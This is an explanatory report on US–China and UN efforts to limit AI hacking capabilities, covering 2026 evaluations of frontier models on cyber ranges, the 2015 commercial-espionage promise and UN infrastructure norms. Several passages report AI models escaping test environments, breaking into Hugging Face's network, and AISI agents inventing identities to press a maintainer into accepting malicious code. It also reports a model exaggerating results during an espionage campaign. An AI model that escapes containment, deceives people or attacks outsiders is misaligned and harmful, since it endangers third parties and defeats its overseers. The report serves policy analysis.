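# International agreements on AI cyber capabilities: precedents, obstacles and possible terms

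## What AI models can do to national networks, and what states could limit

International agreements on AI cyber capabilities are existing or proposed deals by which governments try to limit the harm that artificial intelligence can do to computer networks. The subject combines diplomacy over state hacking with the newer field of AI governance. It became urgent in 2026, when frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) began to take over well-built test networks without human help. The United States and China matter most because their companies build the leading models. In September 2026 the two governments agreed on a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, but it does not restrict the models or how either government uses them.

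The greatest worry is critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure would endanger a country, such as power, water, hospitals and finance. Each state draws up its own list. These systems are hard to secure even when AI is not involved. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a survey of the security research, that they run continuously, combine old equipment with new, and give operators only short windows for testing a change. A power grid can't be shut down for a weekend of repairs the way an office network can.

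### How an intrusion works

An intrusion often starts with a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that lets an attacker do something the owner did not intend. To use it, the attacker needs an exploit, a method or program that uses the flaw to gain access. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the maker does not yet know about, so no update protects against it. Known flaws remain dangerous because many organisations install updates late or never. An attacker with a stolen password may not need a software flaw.

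An attacker can rarely take over a whole network through a single flaw. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a study by the American consultancy Booz Allen, divides an attack into stages. The attacker gathers information about the target, breaks into one machine and secures lasting access to it. The attacker then collects passwords and other credentials and uses them to gain wider privileges and enter more machines, until reaching the objective, typically control of the entire network. Each stage depends on the results of the previous one, and the attacker has to change a plan that fails halfway. Testing a complete intrusion therefore reveals more than testing any single skill.

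### Results on test networks

Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected organisations. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) relays Anthropic's claim that the model had found thousands of zero-days across critical infrastructure on its own. That count comes from the model's developer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before and after release, provided a more independent measure.

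AISI uses simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, to observe attacks from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company network. An attacker needs 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would require 20 hours of human work. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. On separate expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

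The Last Ones was an easy target, though, because nobody defended it and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once somebody had given it access. The model also failed on Cooling Tower, a range that imitates an industrial control system, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the result is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that in May a newer version solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

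AISI then built a more difficult test, Zero Energy, a hardened company network with no deliberately planted way in. It took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had beaten it in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in 11 of 11, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models formed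 hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes three test conditions that favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous requests, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The missing safeguards matter little for diplomacy, because they protect against misuse by the public, and a government that builds or steals a model can do without them. The lack of defenders matters more, because an alert security team would have plenty of time to notice fifteen hours of activity. Zero Energy cannot show how long the models would last against such a team.

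Tests by the security company Irregular also show AI models getting better at finding zero-days in real software and hardware. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% on hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top class, "Elite".

None of this involved a working power grid or a bank. The evidence supports only the claim that by December 2026 a model could take over a competently built but unmonitored company network for less than the price of a plane ticket. Infrastructure operators also have company networks, which often connect to the equipment that does the physical work. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns of AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years.

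### Outside the laboratory

States were using language models for hacking well before Mythos. Saito and colleagues recount that in 2024 Microsoft documented a Russian military intelligence unit using them for routine tasks, such as researching satellite protocols and writing scripts. In November 2025 Anthropic described a state-sponsored espionage campaign in which Claude had a much larger role, doing most of the work while people stepped in at a few decision points. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese group, which targeted about thirty organisations and got into a small number of them. Claude sometimes exaggerated, and reported credentials that did not work.

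Anthropic could report this only because the attackers used its own service, where it can see what customers do. If they had run an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, no company would have been able to see what they were doing. Later cases are less certain. Booz Allen mentions suspected Chinese state actors who by mid-August 2026 had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country, but both the attribution and the account of the attacks remain uncertain.

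Ordinary attackers now use AI models too. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers took software frameworks meant for legitimate security testing and ran them with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC stressed that they exploited no new weaknesses. So the models criminals now use make familiar methods faster and more persistent, but these attacks have not yet shown the abilities demonstrated in Zero Energy.

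Some AI incidents in 2026 had no human attacker. In July, a model that OpenAI was testing escaped its test environment, found previously unknown vulnerabilities and broke into the live network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that a day before acknowledging this, OpenAI had described a separate incident, in which it paused an unreleased model that had left its sealed-off test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. Anthropic disclosed intrusions into outside sites the same month. Both companies paused training on their new models, then largely resumed it with stronger safeguards, according to Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

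Google and Meta had similar incidents. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from all four companies reached real systems during security tests over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. The Hugging Face intrusion, which exploited new vulnerabilities, was unusually sophisticated.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an incident at the institute itself in unusual detail. The institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times across seven models, with safeguards off and internet access deliberately enabled. In 10 of those runs, agents targeted real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several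 identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. One agent also posted public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

The attempts failed, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. The agents already had open access to the internet, so they had not escaped containment. Some had received a faulty prompt implying that no solution existed within the rules, although others misbehaved with proper instructions. Ten runs under such conditions are weak evidence of how often a model in ordinary use would do the same. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises the origin of traffic. This delay is relevant to any scheme for reporting incidents between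 governments, because even a government institute whose job is to watch for this behaviour took three days to notice it.

### The same skill in defence

Hacking ability is dual-use, meaning that it serves both harmful and legitimate purposes. Defenders look for vulnerabilities in the same way as attackers, and they often write working exploits too, because an exploit proves that a flaw is real and shows which repairs are urgent. Unlike attackers, defenders then report the flaw so that the software's maker can write a fix and users can install it.

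Vulnerability discovery seems to have sped up. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, as saying that major suppliers had fixed hundreds of vulnerabilities in one update, and that the project behind Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand in a month. As of early November, experts had seen no matching rise in exploitation. *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes the British government's current trials of frontier models in its own cyber defence.

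The newest models' contribution to this is less certain. Anthropic's figure of thousands of zero-days is its own count, and AISI's ranges measure whether a model can take over a network, not how many flaws it would find for makers to fix. Irregular's tests come closer to measuring that because they require models to find new flaws in real products, and GPT-6 Astra clearly outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on them.

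Fixes also have to be installed. Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker who breaks something by mistake moves on to the next target, but a hospital that installs a bad update has a crisis. The infrastructure constraints that Thapa and colleagues list all delay installation, and in the meantime attackers can learn from a published fix where the flaw was. Finding more flaws may therefore make well-run networks safer and neglected ones more exposed.

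Limits on AI hacking can also hinder defenders. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face turned to a commercial model for help while its network was under attack in July, but the model's guardrails against hacking got in the way of the response team. The company instead defended itself with an open model from the Chinese firm Z.ai.

### Abilities, access and use

States could agree to limit what AI models can do, who can get access to them, or how governments use them. Versions of all three limits were under discussion before the September talks between Washington and Beijing. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, cites a Chinese state television report that the US hoped to restrict "AI models with dangerous capabilities", the US Treasury secretary's interest in keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, and an American proposal to cooperate on monitoring AI-directed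 attacks. These limits would bind different parties and fail in different ways, though people often conflate them.

A limit on abilities would forbid developers to build or release a model above some level of hacking skill. This would address the root of the problem, but it is also the hardest limit to define. Much of the skill comes with being good at programming, which every developer wants. A model's skill level also varies with how many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) it can process. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that cap. A model that stays within the limit when tested with few tokens may therefore exceed it with more. Booz Allen adds that the risk comes from the whole system, including the tools and control software around the model, which outsiders can change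 after any test.

Limits on access restrict who can use a capability without removing it. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can vet customers, refuse requests and close accounts. Users can still get around these controls, but the controls have improved. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to trick the model, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers lose these controls when they release a model's weights, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

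How long a limit on access can delay the spread of hacking capabilities therefore depends on how far open models trail closed ones. AISI found in 2026 that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the hacking performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the newer figure applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in mid-November, anyone could download a model that hacks equally well between March and June 2027. This is a rough estimate, and AISI warned that its measurement does not predict whether open models will repeat the more recent jumps. Still, an agreement on access that left out open-weight models would delay the spread only by months.

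A limit on use would bind governments, which might promise to keep AI-run operations away from hospitals or power grids, or to require a human decision before an attack. Such promises need no definition of a dangerous model and would still apply to the next generation of technology. Existing law already limits use in armed conflict, where states must distinguish civilians from combatants and direct attacks only at combatants. Saito and colleagues show where autonomous systems create problems for this rule. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under the usual test, this means that their act caused the harm in one causal step or was an integral part of a coordinated operation that did. A volunteer hacker who gives an AI system a broad goal and walks away meets neither condition, because the system makes the harmful decisions later. The test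 therefore treats the hacker like a weapons scientist, who keeps that protection.

Promises about use also have a larger gap, because they assume that a government is behind the attack. Criminals using a downloaded model have made no such promises, and neither OpenAI nor AISI told its agents to target outsiders. For those cases, states would need rules on access or on how developers test their models, or at least a way to tell each other quickly that an intrusion was an accident.

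### The forms an agreement can take

States must also choose how firmly to bind themselves to any limits. A treaty is a written agreement that binds its parties under international law. It usually needs domestic approval as well as a signature, which makes it slow to conclude and awkward to abandon. A political commitment is a promise between governments without legal force. Leaders can make one quickly, and a successor can drop it just as quickly, though with some damage to the state's reputation. Norms are looser still. They are agreed standards of how states should behave, usually with no legal force or penalties, and they have influence because other states are ready to criticise a breach.

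Confidence-building measures, such as hotlines and data exchanges, lower the risk that one side misreads the other, but they do not limit weapons or forbid conduct. The channel of September 2026 is one such measure. These measures have an unusual use for AI, because a government that finds a foreign company's model inside its networks has to decide within hours whether it faces an attack or a test gone wrong.

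Verification is how one party checks that another is complying with an agreement. An agreement can include or omit verification whether or not it is legally binding. The checks required depend on what the agreement limits. Limits on models' abilities require testing the models, possibly including ones that a company has not released. Limits on access require examining how developers screen customers and protect their files. Verifying limits on use depends almost entirely on attribution, which means establishing who carried out a cyber operation. AI makes attribution harder when two rival states, a criminal gang and an unsupervised test may all be running the same downloaded model.

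## The 2015 US–China promise on commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither the US nor the Chinese government would steal business secrets through hacking to benefit its own industry. This political commitment limited how the two countries used hacking, but both kept their hackers and tools, and neither accepted inspections. Security companies and intelligence agencies monitored hacking activity afterwards, so the case offers some evidence of whether a promise between these two governments changes their behaviour.

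### From the personnel breach to the summit

The United States had complained about Chinese commercial hacking for years before the 2015 promise. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by the American security company FireEye, dates the public pressure to early 2013, when the company published evidence tying years of corporate theft to a unit of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military. Obama raised the matter with Xi that June, but China denied that its military was involved. In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five PLA officers, the first time it had charged foreign government personnel with commercial hacking. In April 2015 Obama signed an order allowing sanctions on people and organisations behind serious hacking.

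Two months later, the public learned of a breach at the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps the US government's staff records. Hackers had taken the personal data of some 22 million people, and officials blamed China. The breach added to the pressure for a deal, but it was awkward for the US to complain about, because American spies would gladly have stolen the same kind of records from China. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that the breach was intelligence collection, not an attack.

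The negotiation took less than four weeks. On 30 August the Washington Post reported that the White House was drawing up sanctions against Chinese companies and individuals that had profited from stolen secrets. Glaser and Vitello (2016) say in *Xi's First State Visit to US* that the leak was timed to force action before Xi arrived in late September. Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, was in Beijing around then and apparently warned that inaction would spoil the summit. Xi agreed to send an envoy.

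The envoy was Meng Jianzhu, the Communist Party's head of domestic security. Meng was in Washington from 9 to 12 September and met the homeland security secretary, the FBI director and Rice, according to the White House's *Readout of Senior Administration Officials' Meeting* (2015). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Week in Review* (2015) quotes a description of the talks as "ugly". They ended with an all-night meeting and, Fortune (2015) reported, a decision not to let sanctions overshadow the visit. Obama kept up the pressure in public, calling the theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop" on 16 September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*.

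### What the promise covered

According to the *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the two governments agreed not to "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking, including trade secrets and other confidential business information. The promise applied only to theft intended to give "competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

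An intrusion breaks the promise only if a government carried it out or knowingly supported it, the hackers took business information, and they did so to help companies compete. Investigators can often establish the theft, but the sponsor is harder to prove. The purpose is harder still, because the same stolen file can be useful to both an air force and a manufacturer, as in FireEye's example of navigation technology. The China Story's *Xi in DC* points out that the governments never defined the difference between commercial and security espionage. China's broad idea of national security covers whole sectors of its economy, so much espionage could count as either.

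The promise still allowed espionage for security purposes, which suited Washington. Obama said that the US did not hack for commercial gain, so the promise required him to give up little. Xi had told the Wall Street Journal three days earlier that the Chinese government did not steal commercial secrets "in any form", so he could sign without admitting anything. He still made a concession in principle by accepting the American distinction between security and commercial spying, and Glaser and Vitello report that some Chinese analysts privately criticised him for it.

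The word "knowingly" also limited the promise. In the White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Obama recounts Xi saying he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people. Obama accepted this, but asked for proof that China was not sponsoring the hackers and would act against those it learned of. A separate trade passage in the outcome list covers theft of business secrets by any method, including through bribed employees, but says only that states "should not" do it.

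The agreement's procedures were mostly for law enforcement. Each government would respond promptly to the other's requests for information and help, investigate hacking from its own territory, and report the results "as appropriate". Ministers would hold a dialogue by the end of 2015, and twice a year after that, to review how well this was working. Officials could use a hotline to escalate stalled requests. Lynch and Johnson, the American ministers in charge, described the dialogue in *Joint Statement* as a way to ensure that both sides kept their commitments. The dialogue had no power to carry out inspections or to rule that a government had broken those commitments.

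The two governments first met on 1 December 2015 and agreed on guidelines for requests, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015). Officials rehearsed a joint response in April 2016. The Diplomat's *China-US Talks on Cybercrime* (2016) reports that at a second meeting that June, they settled the hotline's procedures and planned to test it by September. A third meeting followed in December, as recorded in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016). Britain also obtained a similar promise from China, and in November 2015 the leaders of the G20, the group of large economies, endorsed the same rule.

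### The infrastructure ban that did not arrive

Shortly before the summit, The Day's *U.S., China seek arms deal for cyberspace*, a reprinted New York Times story, reported that negotiators were discussing a different agreement, in which each country would promise not to be the first to cripple the other's critical infrastructure with cyberweapons in peacetime. The agreement would have protected power stations, banks, mobile phone networks and hospitals. Officials did not expect it to cover the theft of business secrets.

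People in the Obama administration compared the effort to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere but let them continue underground. Joseph Nye, a Harvard scholar of American power, thought a ban might produce some self-restraint but asked what it would be worth if nobody could verify it. The US also had reasons to hesitate. Its military plants code in foreign networks in peacetime to learn how they work and to prepare for a possible war, which a strictly worded ban might have forbidden. China had placed similar code in American networks. The US had also already attacked infrastructure in peacetime. *Arms Control in Cyberspace?* (Litwak and King, 2015) notes that the American computer worm Stuxnet destroyed more than 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site in 2010.

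An official had warned that the presidents might offer only a "generic embrace" of a United Nations code of conduct, and that is what happened. In the outcome list, the two governments welcomed a UN expert report of July 2015, which contained a norm against damaging critical infrastructure, and set up a group of senior experts for further talks. The list contains no bilateral ban on attacking such infrastructure, and Obama announced none at the news conference. Glaser and Vitello, however, write that the two sides agreed to spare each other's infrastructure in peacetime and left the definition for later. Litwak and King, writing in October 2015, describe the ban as still under negotiation, which fits the official text better.

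The summit produced the promise that officials had not expected and postponed the one they had been discussing. A likely reason is that the sanctions threat concerned stolen business secrets, while nobody was threatening China over attacks on power stations. The US was also reluctant to accept limits on itself.

### What FireEye counted

Nine months after the summit, FireEye published the most detailed public study of compliance. It reviewed 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. It found 262 cases between early 2013 and mid-2016 in which one of these groups broke into a victim's network. Of these, 182 were in the US and the rest were in 25 other countries. The data came from FireEye's breach investigations, the customer networks it monitored and its detection products.

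FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reports that FireEye's monthly count of intrusions fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016. FireEye had tracked 60 to 70 Chinese groups in 2013, and between September 2015 and June 2016 it saw 13 groups break into companies in the US, Europe and Japan.

But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. Hacking dipped further just before Xi's visit, which FireEye thought China might have arranged to avoid embarrassment. Comparing only the years before and after the summit would therefore overstate the promise's effect.

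Some hacking continued. In April and May 2016, three groups entered the networks of four semiconductor firms, though FireEye did not see any data leave. Another group was in an American technology company's network from August 2015 to March 2016, where it gathered data on navigation software and apparently prepared to remove it. Either case might have been a violation of the agreement or military spying that the agreement permitted.

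FireEye's figures included only the intrusions it detected, and what it could detect depended on where its customers were. It linked groups to China through clues such as language settings and working hours, which an AI-run attack may not leave behind. Still, Sanger (2016), in *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds*, reported that American intelligence officials largely agreed with FireEye's conclusions. In Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), private security executives and government advisers said that China appeared to be keeping its word.

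The early signs had been worse. Segal's *The Top Five Cyber Policy Developments of 2015* notes that security companies reported new attacks on drug companies within three weeks of the summit. That November, Bill Evanina, the head of US counterintelligence, said he had seen "no indication" of a change. These doubts predate most of the low monthly counts, so they don't refute FireEye's findings, but they suggest that the promise had no immediate effect that American companies could notice.

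### Why the intrusions fell

The threat of sanctions explains the promise much better than it explains the decline. It cannot have started the decline, which began before the new order gave Obama the power to impose sanctions in April 2015. Segal judged that the threat "seemed to have worked", but wondered whether China had really changed or was making a tactical move to protect the summit.

The indictments of May 2014 fit the dates far better, since the fall in hacking began within weeks. The five officers were unlikely ever to be tried in the US, and many people there doubted that charging them would achieve anything, but FireEye thought Beijing had probably taken the charges more seriously than the doubters did. Segal relays a less encouraging account from unnamed officials, who told the Washington Post that the charges had moved much of the hacking from the PLA to the Ministry of State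 Security, China's civilian intelligence service.

Xi was also reforming the military. He wanted to bring its scattered hacking units under central control, and his anti-corruption campaign punished officers who used state resources for their own ends. These changes could have ended much of the freelance theft without any foreign pressure. The timing fits this explanation less closely, because the reorganisation that gave cyber operations their own branch came only at the end of 2015. FireEye also found no sign of a coordinated change. One group used the same tools against chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the US from mid-2014 to June 2016. Another stopped breaching American organisations and turned to targets in Taiwan, India and Japan.

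Other hackers also turned to targets outside the US. In Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in the US* (2016), a researcher at the Russian security company Kaspersky said that espionage against Russia, India, Japan and South Korea had surged since late 2015. The researcher said that one group, Mirage, had apparently ended a spree against the US energy sector to concentrate on governments and diplomats in Russia and other former Soviet republics. Hackers who kept attacking companies may have become harder to catch. FireEye described the remaining threat as "less voluminous but more focused", and a drop in detected intrusions could mean that hackers had either stopped or become better at avoiding detection.

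The dates don't establish a single cause of the decline, but exposure and the indictments are the most plausible trigger, and military reform was probably a slower influence. The promise may have deepened or prolonged the decline. We can't tell by how much from FireEye's figures, because the decline had already begun and we have no comparison without the promise. FireEye treated the agreement as one event among changes that had been under way for years.

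### The charges of 2018

By 2018 the US government had decided that China was not complying. An American report that March, quoted by Asia Times, concluded that China was continuing its long-standing practice of hacking US firms for commercial information. In December the Justice Department charged two men, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, with hacking for a group called APT10 in association with the Ministry of State Security, one of the agencies China had named to take part in the ministerial dialogue.

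APT10 allegedly broke into managed service providers, which store and manage other firms' data, and through them reached clients in at least a dozen countries. One such break-in can expose many businesses, so theft can be extensive even when intrusions are few. In *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*, Rosenstein said the activity violated the 2015 commitment. As evidence of a commercial motive, he noted that many victims worked in industries that China's "Made in China 2025" plan had marked for development. This evidence is circumstantial, and no court has yet tested the indictment's accusations. Britain still agreed with the American finding. The Jakarta Post's *US indicts Chinese govt hackers over attacks in 12 countries* (2018) quotes the foreign secretary, Jeremy Hunt, as saying that the hacking went against China's promises to Britain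 and the G20.

China has consistently denied any part in such theft. Chinese state media reported that, at the first ministerial dialogue, the two sides discussed the breach of American personnel records as an ordinary crime that investigators had solved. The US did not comment on that claim. The 2015 arrangements included no way to settle such disputes.

Punishment was also less certain than in 2015. Miller Politics' *U.S. Charges China Intelligence Officers Over Hacking Companies and Agencies*, a weak source because it is an unsigned copy of a press report, says the US administration had planned sanctions on Chinese entities that gained from the hacking but held off to protect trade talks. Some officials complained privately that indictments alone would do little.

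If that account is right, the main weakness of a promise backed by a threat is that the threat has to last as long as the promise. In September 2015 the threat was specific and had a deadline, and Xi had a state visit to protect, so the US got a narrow promise in under a month, on terms that neither side found humiliating. Holding China to it required the US to remain willing to impose sanctions years later, when doing so would have meant giving up something else it wanted. It also required proof of a commercial motive, which a government can always deny. The abandoned infrastructure ban would have avoided that second problem, since an attack that shut down a hospital would break it whatever the attacker's motive, although the victim would still have had to show who did it.

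## UN norms against attacking critical infrastructure

In 2015, Obama and Xi welcomed a norm against damaging critical infrastructure, and all UN members have endorsed it through the General Assembly. The norm is voluntary, however, and its wording leaves room for much of what militaries and intelligence services do inside foreign networks.

### How twenty governments agreed

The UN took up the security of computer networks in 1998. From 2004, the General Assembly asked a series of small groups of officials from selected countries to study the subject. Each group could issue a report only if every member agreed. *Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security Existing and potential threats* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that the first group failed to agree in 2004. In 2010 the second group noted attacks on critical infrastructure, and in 2013 the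 third agreed that international law applies to what states do with computers.

The fourth group had members from 20 countries, including the United States, China, Russia, Britain and Israel. It met four times between July 2014 and June 2015, and the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) lists the eleven norms it produced. The United States had pressed for the norms on infrastructure and emergency response teams, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report* treats their adoption as an American success. China, Russia and four Central Asian countries had proposed their own code of conduct, which the experts noted in one sentence but did not endorse.

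The experts made the norms easy to accept. They called them voluntary and added that no norm limits an action that international law otherwise allows, so a government that considers an operation lawful can still carry it out. They also wrote that governments should substantiate their accusations, and that an attack launched from a country's territory may not be enough to blame that country's government, a point China had often made in its own defence. Only 20 governments had agreed to the report, but in December 2015 the General Assembly called on all UN members to follow its guidance.

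### Four norms that bear on AI hacking

Under the infrastructure norm, a state should not carry out or knowingly support an operation that "intentionally damages" critical infrastructure or impairs its service to the public. The norm covers only operations that are contrary to the state's "obligations under international law". The report's summary omits this qualification, so the norm looks like a flat ban there. Governments disagree about which cyber operations are illegal, so they can disagree about what the norm forbids. In wartime, the norm does not rule out attacks on infrastructure that serves military purposes, provided they comply with the law of armed conflict.

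The norm on computer emergency response teams, which coordinate a country's response to serious intrusions, has no such qualification, so it is the clearest of the four. Under it, a state should not harm the systems of another state's authorised teams or use its own teams for attacks. The norm protects only a small number of organisations. Many governments also list these teams as critical infrastructure.

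States also should not knowingly let others use their territory for "internationally wrongful acts", meaning breaches of a state's legal obligations. A later UN expert group explained in its 2021 report what this involves. The victim's government notifies the country the attack comes from, which should acknowledge the message and take reasonable steps to end the attack, or ask for help if it lacks the skill. It is not expected to monitor everything on its networks. The experts applied this to private hackers as well as to states, but did not explain when a private crime counts as an internationally wrongful act. Under a separate norm, states should respond when another country requests help with an attack on its critical infrastructure, whether or not the attack meets that definition.

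The territory norm could matter for commercial AI models. If a foreign gang ran attacks through a model in an American data centre, the US government would not breach the norm merely by failing to notice, but it would have to act once the victim's government notified it. If the gang instead downloaded an open-weight model and ran it in a third country, the victim's government would have to notify that country, and the country where the model was developed could do little.

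Under the fourth norm, states should encourage people to report vulnerabilities responsibly and should share information about remedies. In 2021 the experts suggested legal protection for researchers, limits on the commercial trade in vulnerabilities, and rules for how governments handle the ones they know about. Neither expert group told governments to disclose every vulnerability their own spies find. This omission matters more as AI models find more zero-days, because a government with access to such a model could either get many more vulnerabilities fixed or build up a larger private stock.

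### From expert groups to a permanent forum

The fifth expert group finished without agreement in 2017. The General Assembly then set up a sixth, along with a working group that any UN member could join, and both reached consensus in 2021. A second working group met from 2021 to July 2025 under the Singaporean diplomat Burhan Gafoor. The United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025) reaffirmed the eleven norms but added none, although governments had proposed several. The group did not finish a checklist of practical steps for carrying out the norms. It made more progress with a directory of officials whom other governments can contact after a serious incident, and in March 2025 Gafoor held exercises in which states practised using it.

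In its report's chapter on threats, the working group wrote that language models had lowered the barriers to malicious activity, for example through AI-generated malware, and that AI could also improve security. The chapter on norms does not mention AI.

The members also agreed on a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism. *The OEWG ends and a new UN cybersecurity permanent mechanism is born* (2025), by the campaign group Global Partners Digital, called this a major achievement but raised serious concerns about the concessions made to reach consensus. The Mechanism works in five-year cycles, with a plenary and meetings of two thematic groups in each of the first four years and a review conference in the fifth. Decisions require consensus, so any government can block them. *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026), by the European research project EU Cyber Direct,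 describes how the Mechanism inherited an old dispute between governments that want new binding obligations and those that want to put the existing norms into practice first. Russia called for binding agreements at the first plenary, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), while the Pacific island states and the EU put existing norms first.

The Mechanism spent much of its first year on procedure. The organisational session in March 2026 ended without agreement on an agenda or on who should lead the thematic groups, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security discusses procedures, debates co-facilitator appointments*. The chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, later appointed the leaders. The automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026) shows that the Chinese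 delegate objected at the July plenary that nobody had ever made such appointments without consensus. Governments also excluded 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied to attend. Any one government could block an applicant without giving a reason. Estonia did publish its reasons for excluding Positive Technologies, a Russian security company that the EU accuses of supporting Russian hacking. EU Cyber Direct notes that many of the excluded applicants run networks or research attacks on them, so delegates lost expertise that most foreign ministries lack.

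AI came up repeatedly in July. The EU told the plenary that new models were exploiting zero-days almost as soon as they were discovered. The International Committee of the Red Cross warned of indiscriminate attacks and uncontrolled escalation, and the African Union wanted a thematic group to take up the subject. China submitted a position paper that called for updated international rules and a response to AI-related cyber risks, and asserted every country's right to choose its own AI technology without pressure to take sides (summarised in Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance*, 2026). The United States and China could therefore agree that AI makes hacking more dangerous but still disagree about restricting access to models.

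The delegates agreed on agendas for the 2026 and 2027 plenaries, but EU Cyber Direct's account of the session mentions no new rule on AI. The thematic groups are due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December 2026. Their meetings are informal, so they can only recommend measures. EU Cyber Direct expects modest results from the first cycle, such as turning the contact directory into a working crisis tool and agreeing on how the existing norms apply to ransomware. López also co-chairs the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which could help delegates connect the two subjects.

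### Whose infrastructure counts as critical

The norms protect critical infrastructure without defining it. In 2021 the experts confirmed that each state decides what to include, and the working group repeated this in 2025. The experts gave examples, including power, water, hospitals, schools, banks, transport and elections, but said that governments could add others.

The national lists differ widely. *The Limits of a US-China Cyber Deal*, in The Diplomat, quotes an analysis by Alex Grigsby of the Council on Foreign Relations, who counted sixteen sectors in the United States, thirteen in Japan, ten in Canada and nine in Germany. Some sectors are so broad that almost any disruptive attack would affect one of them. Grigsby argued that even the 2014 hack of the film studio Sony Pictures could count as an attack on critical infrastructure under the American definition. Ghana told the July plenary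 that it recognised thirteen sectors and registered and audited the systems in them. Several Pacific states were still identifying theirs.

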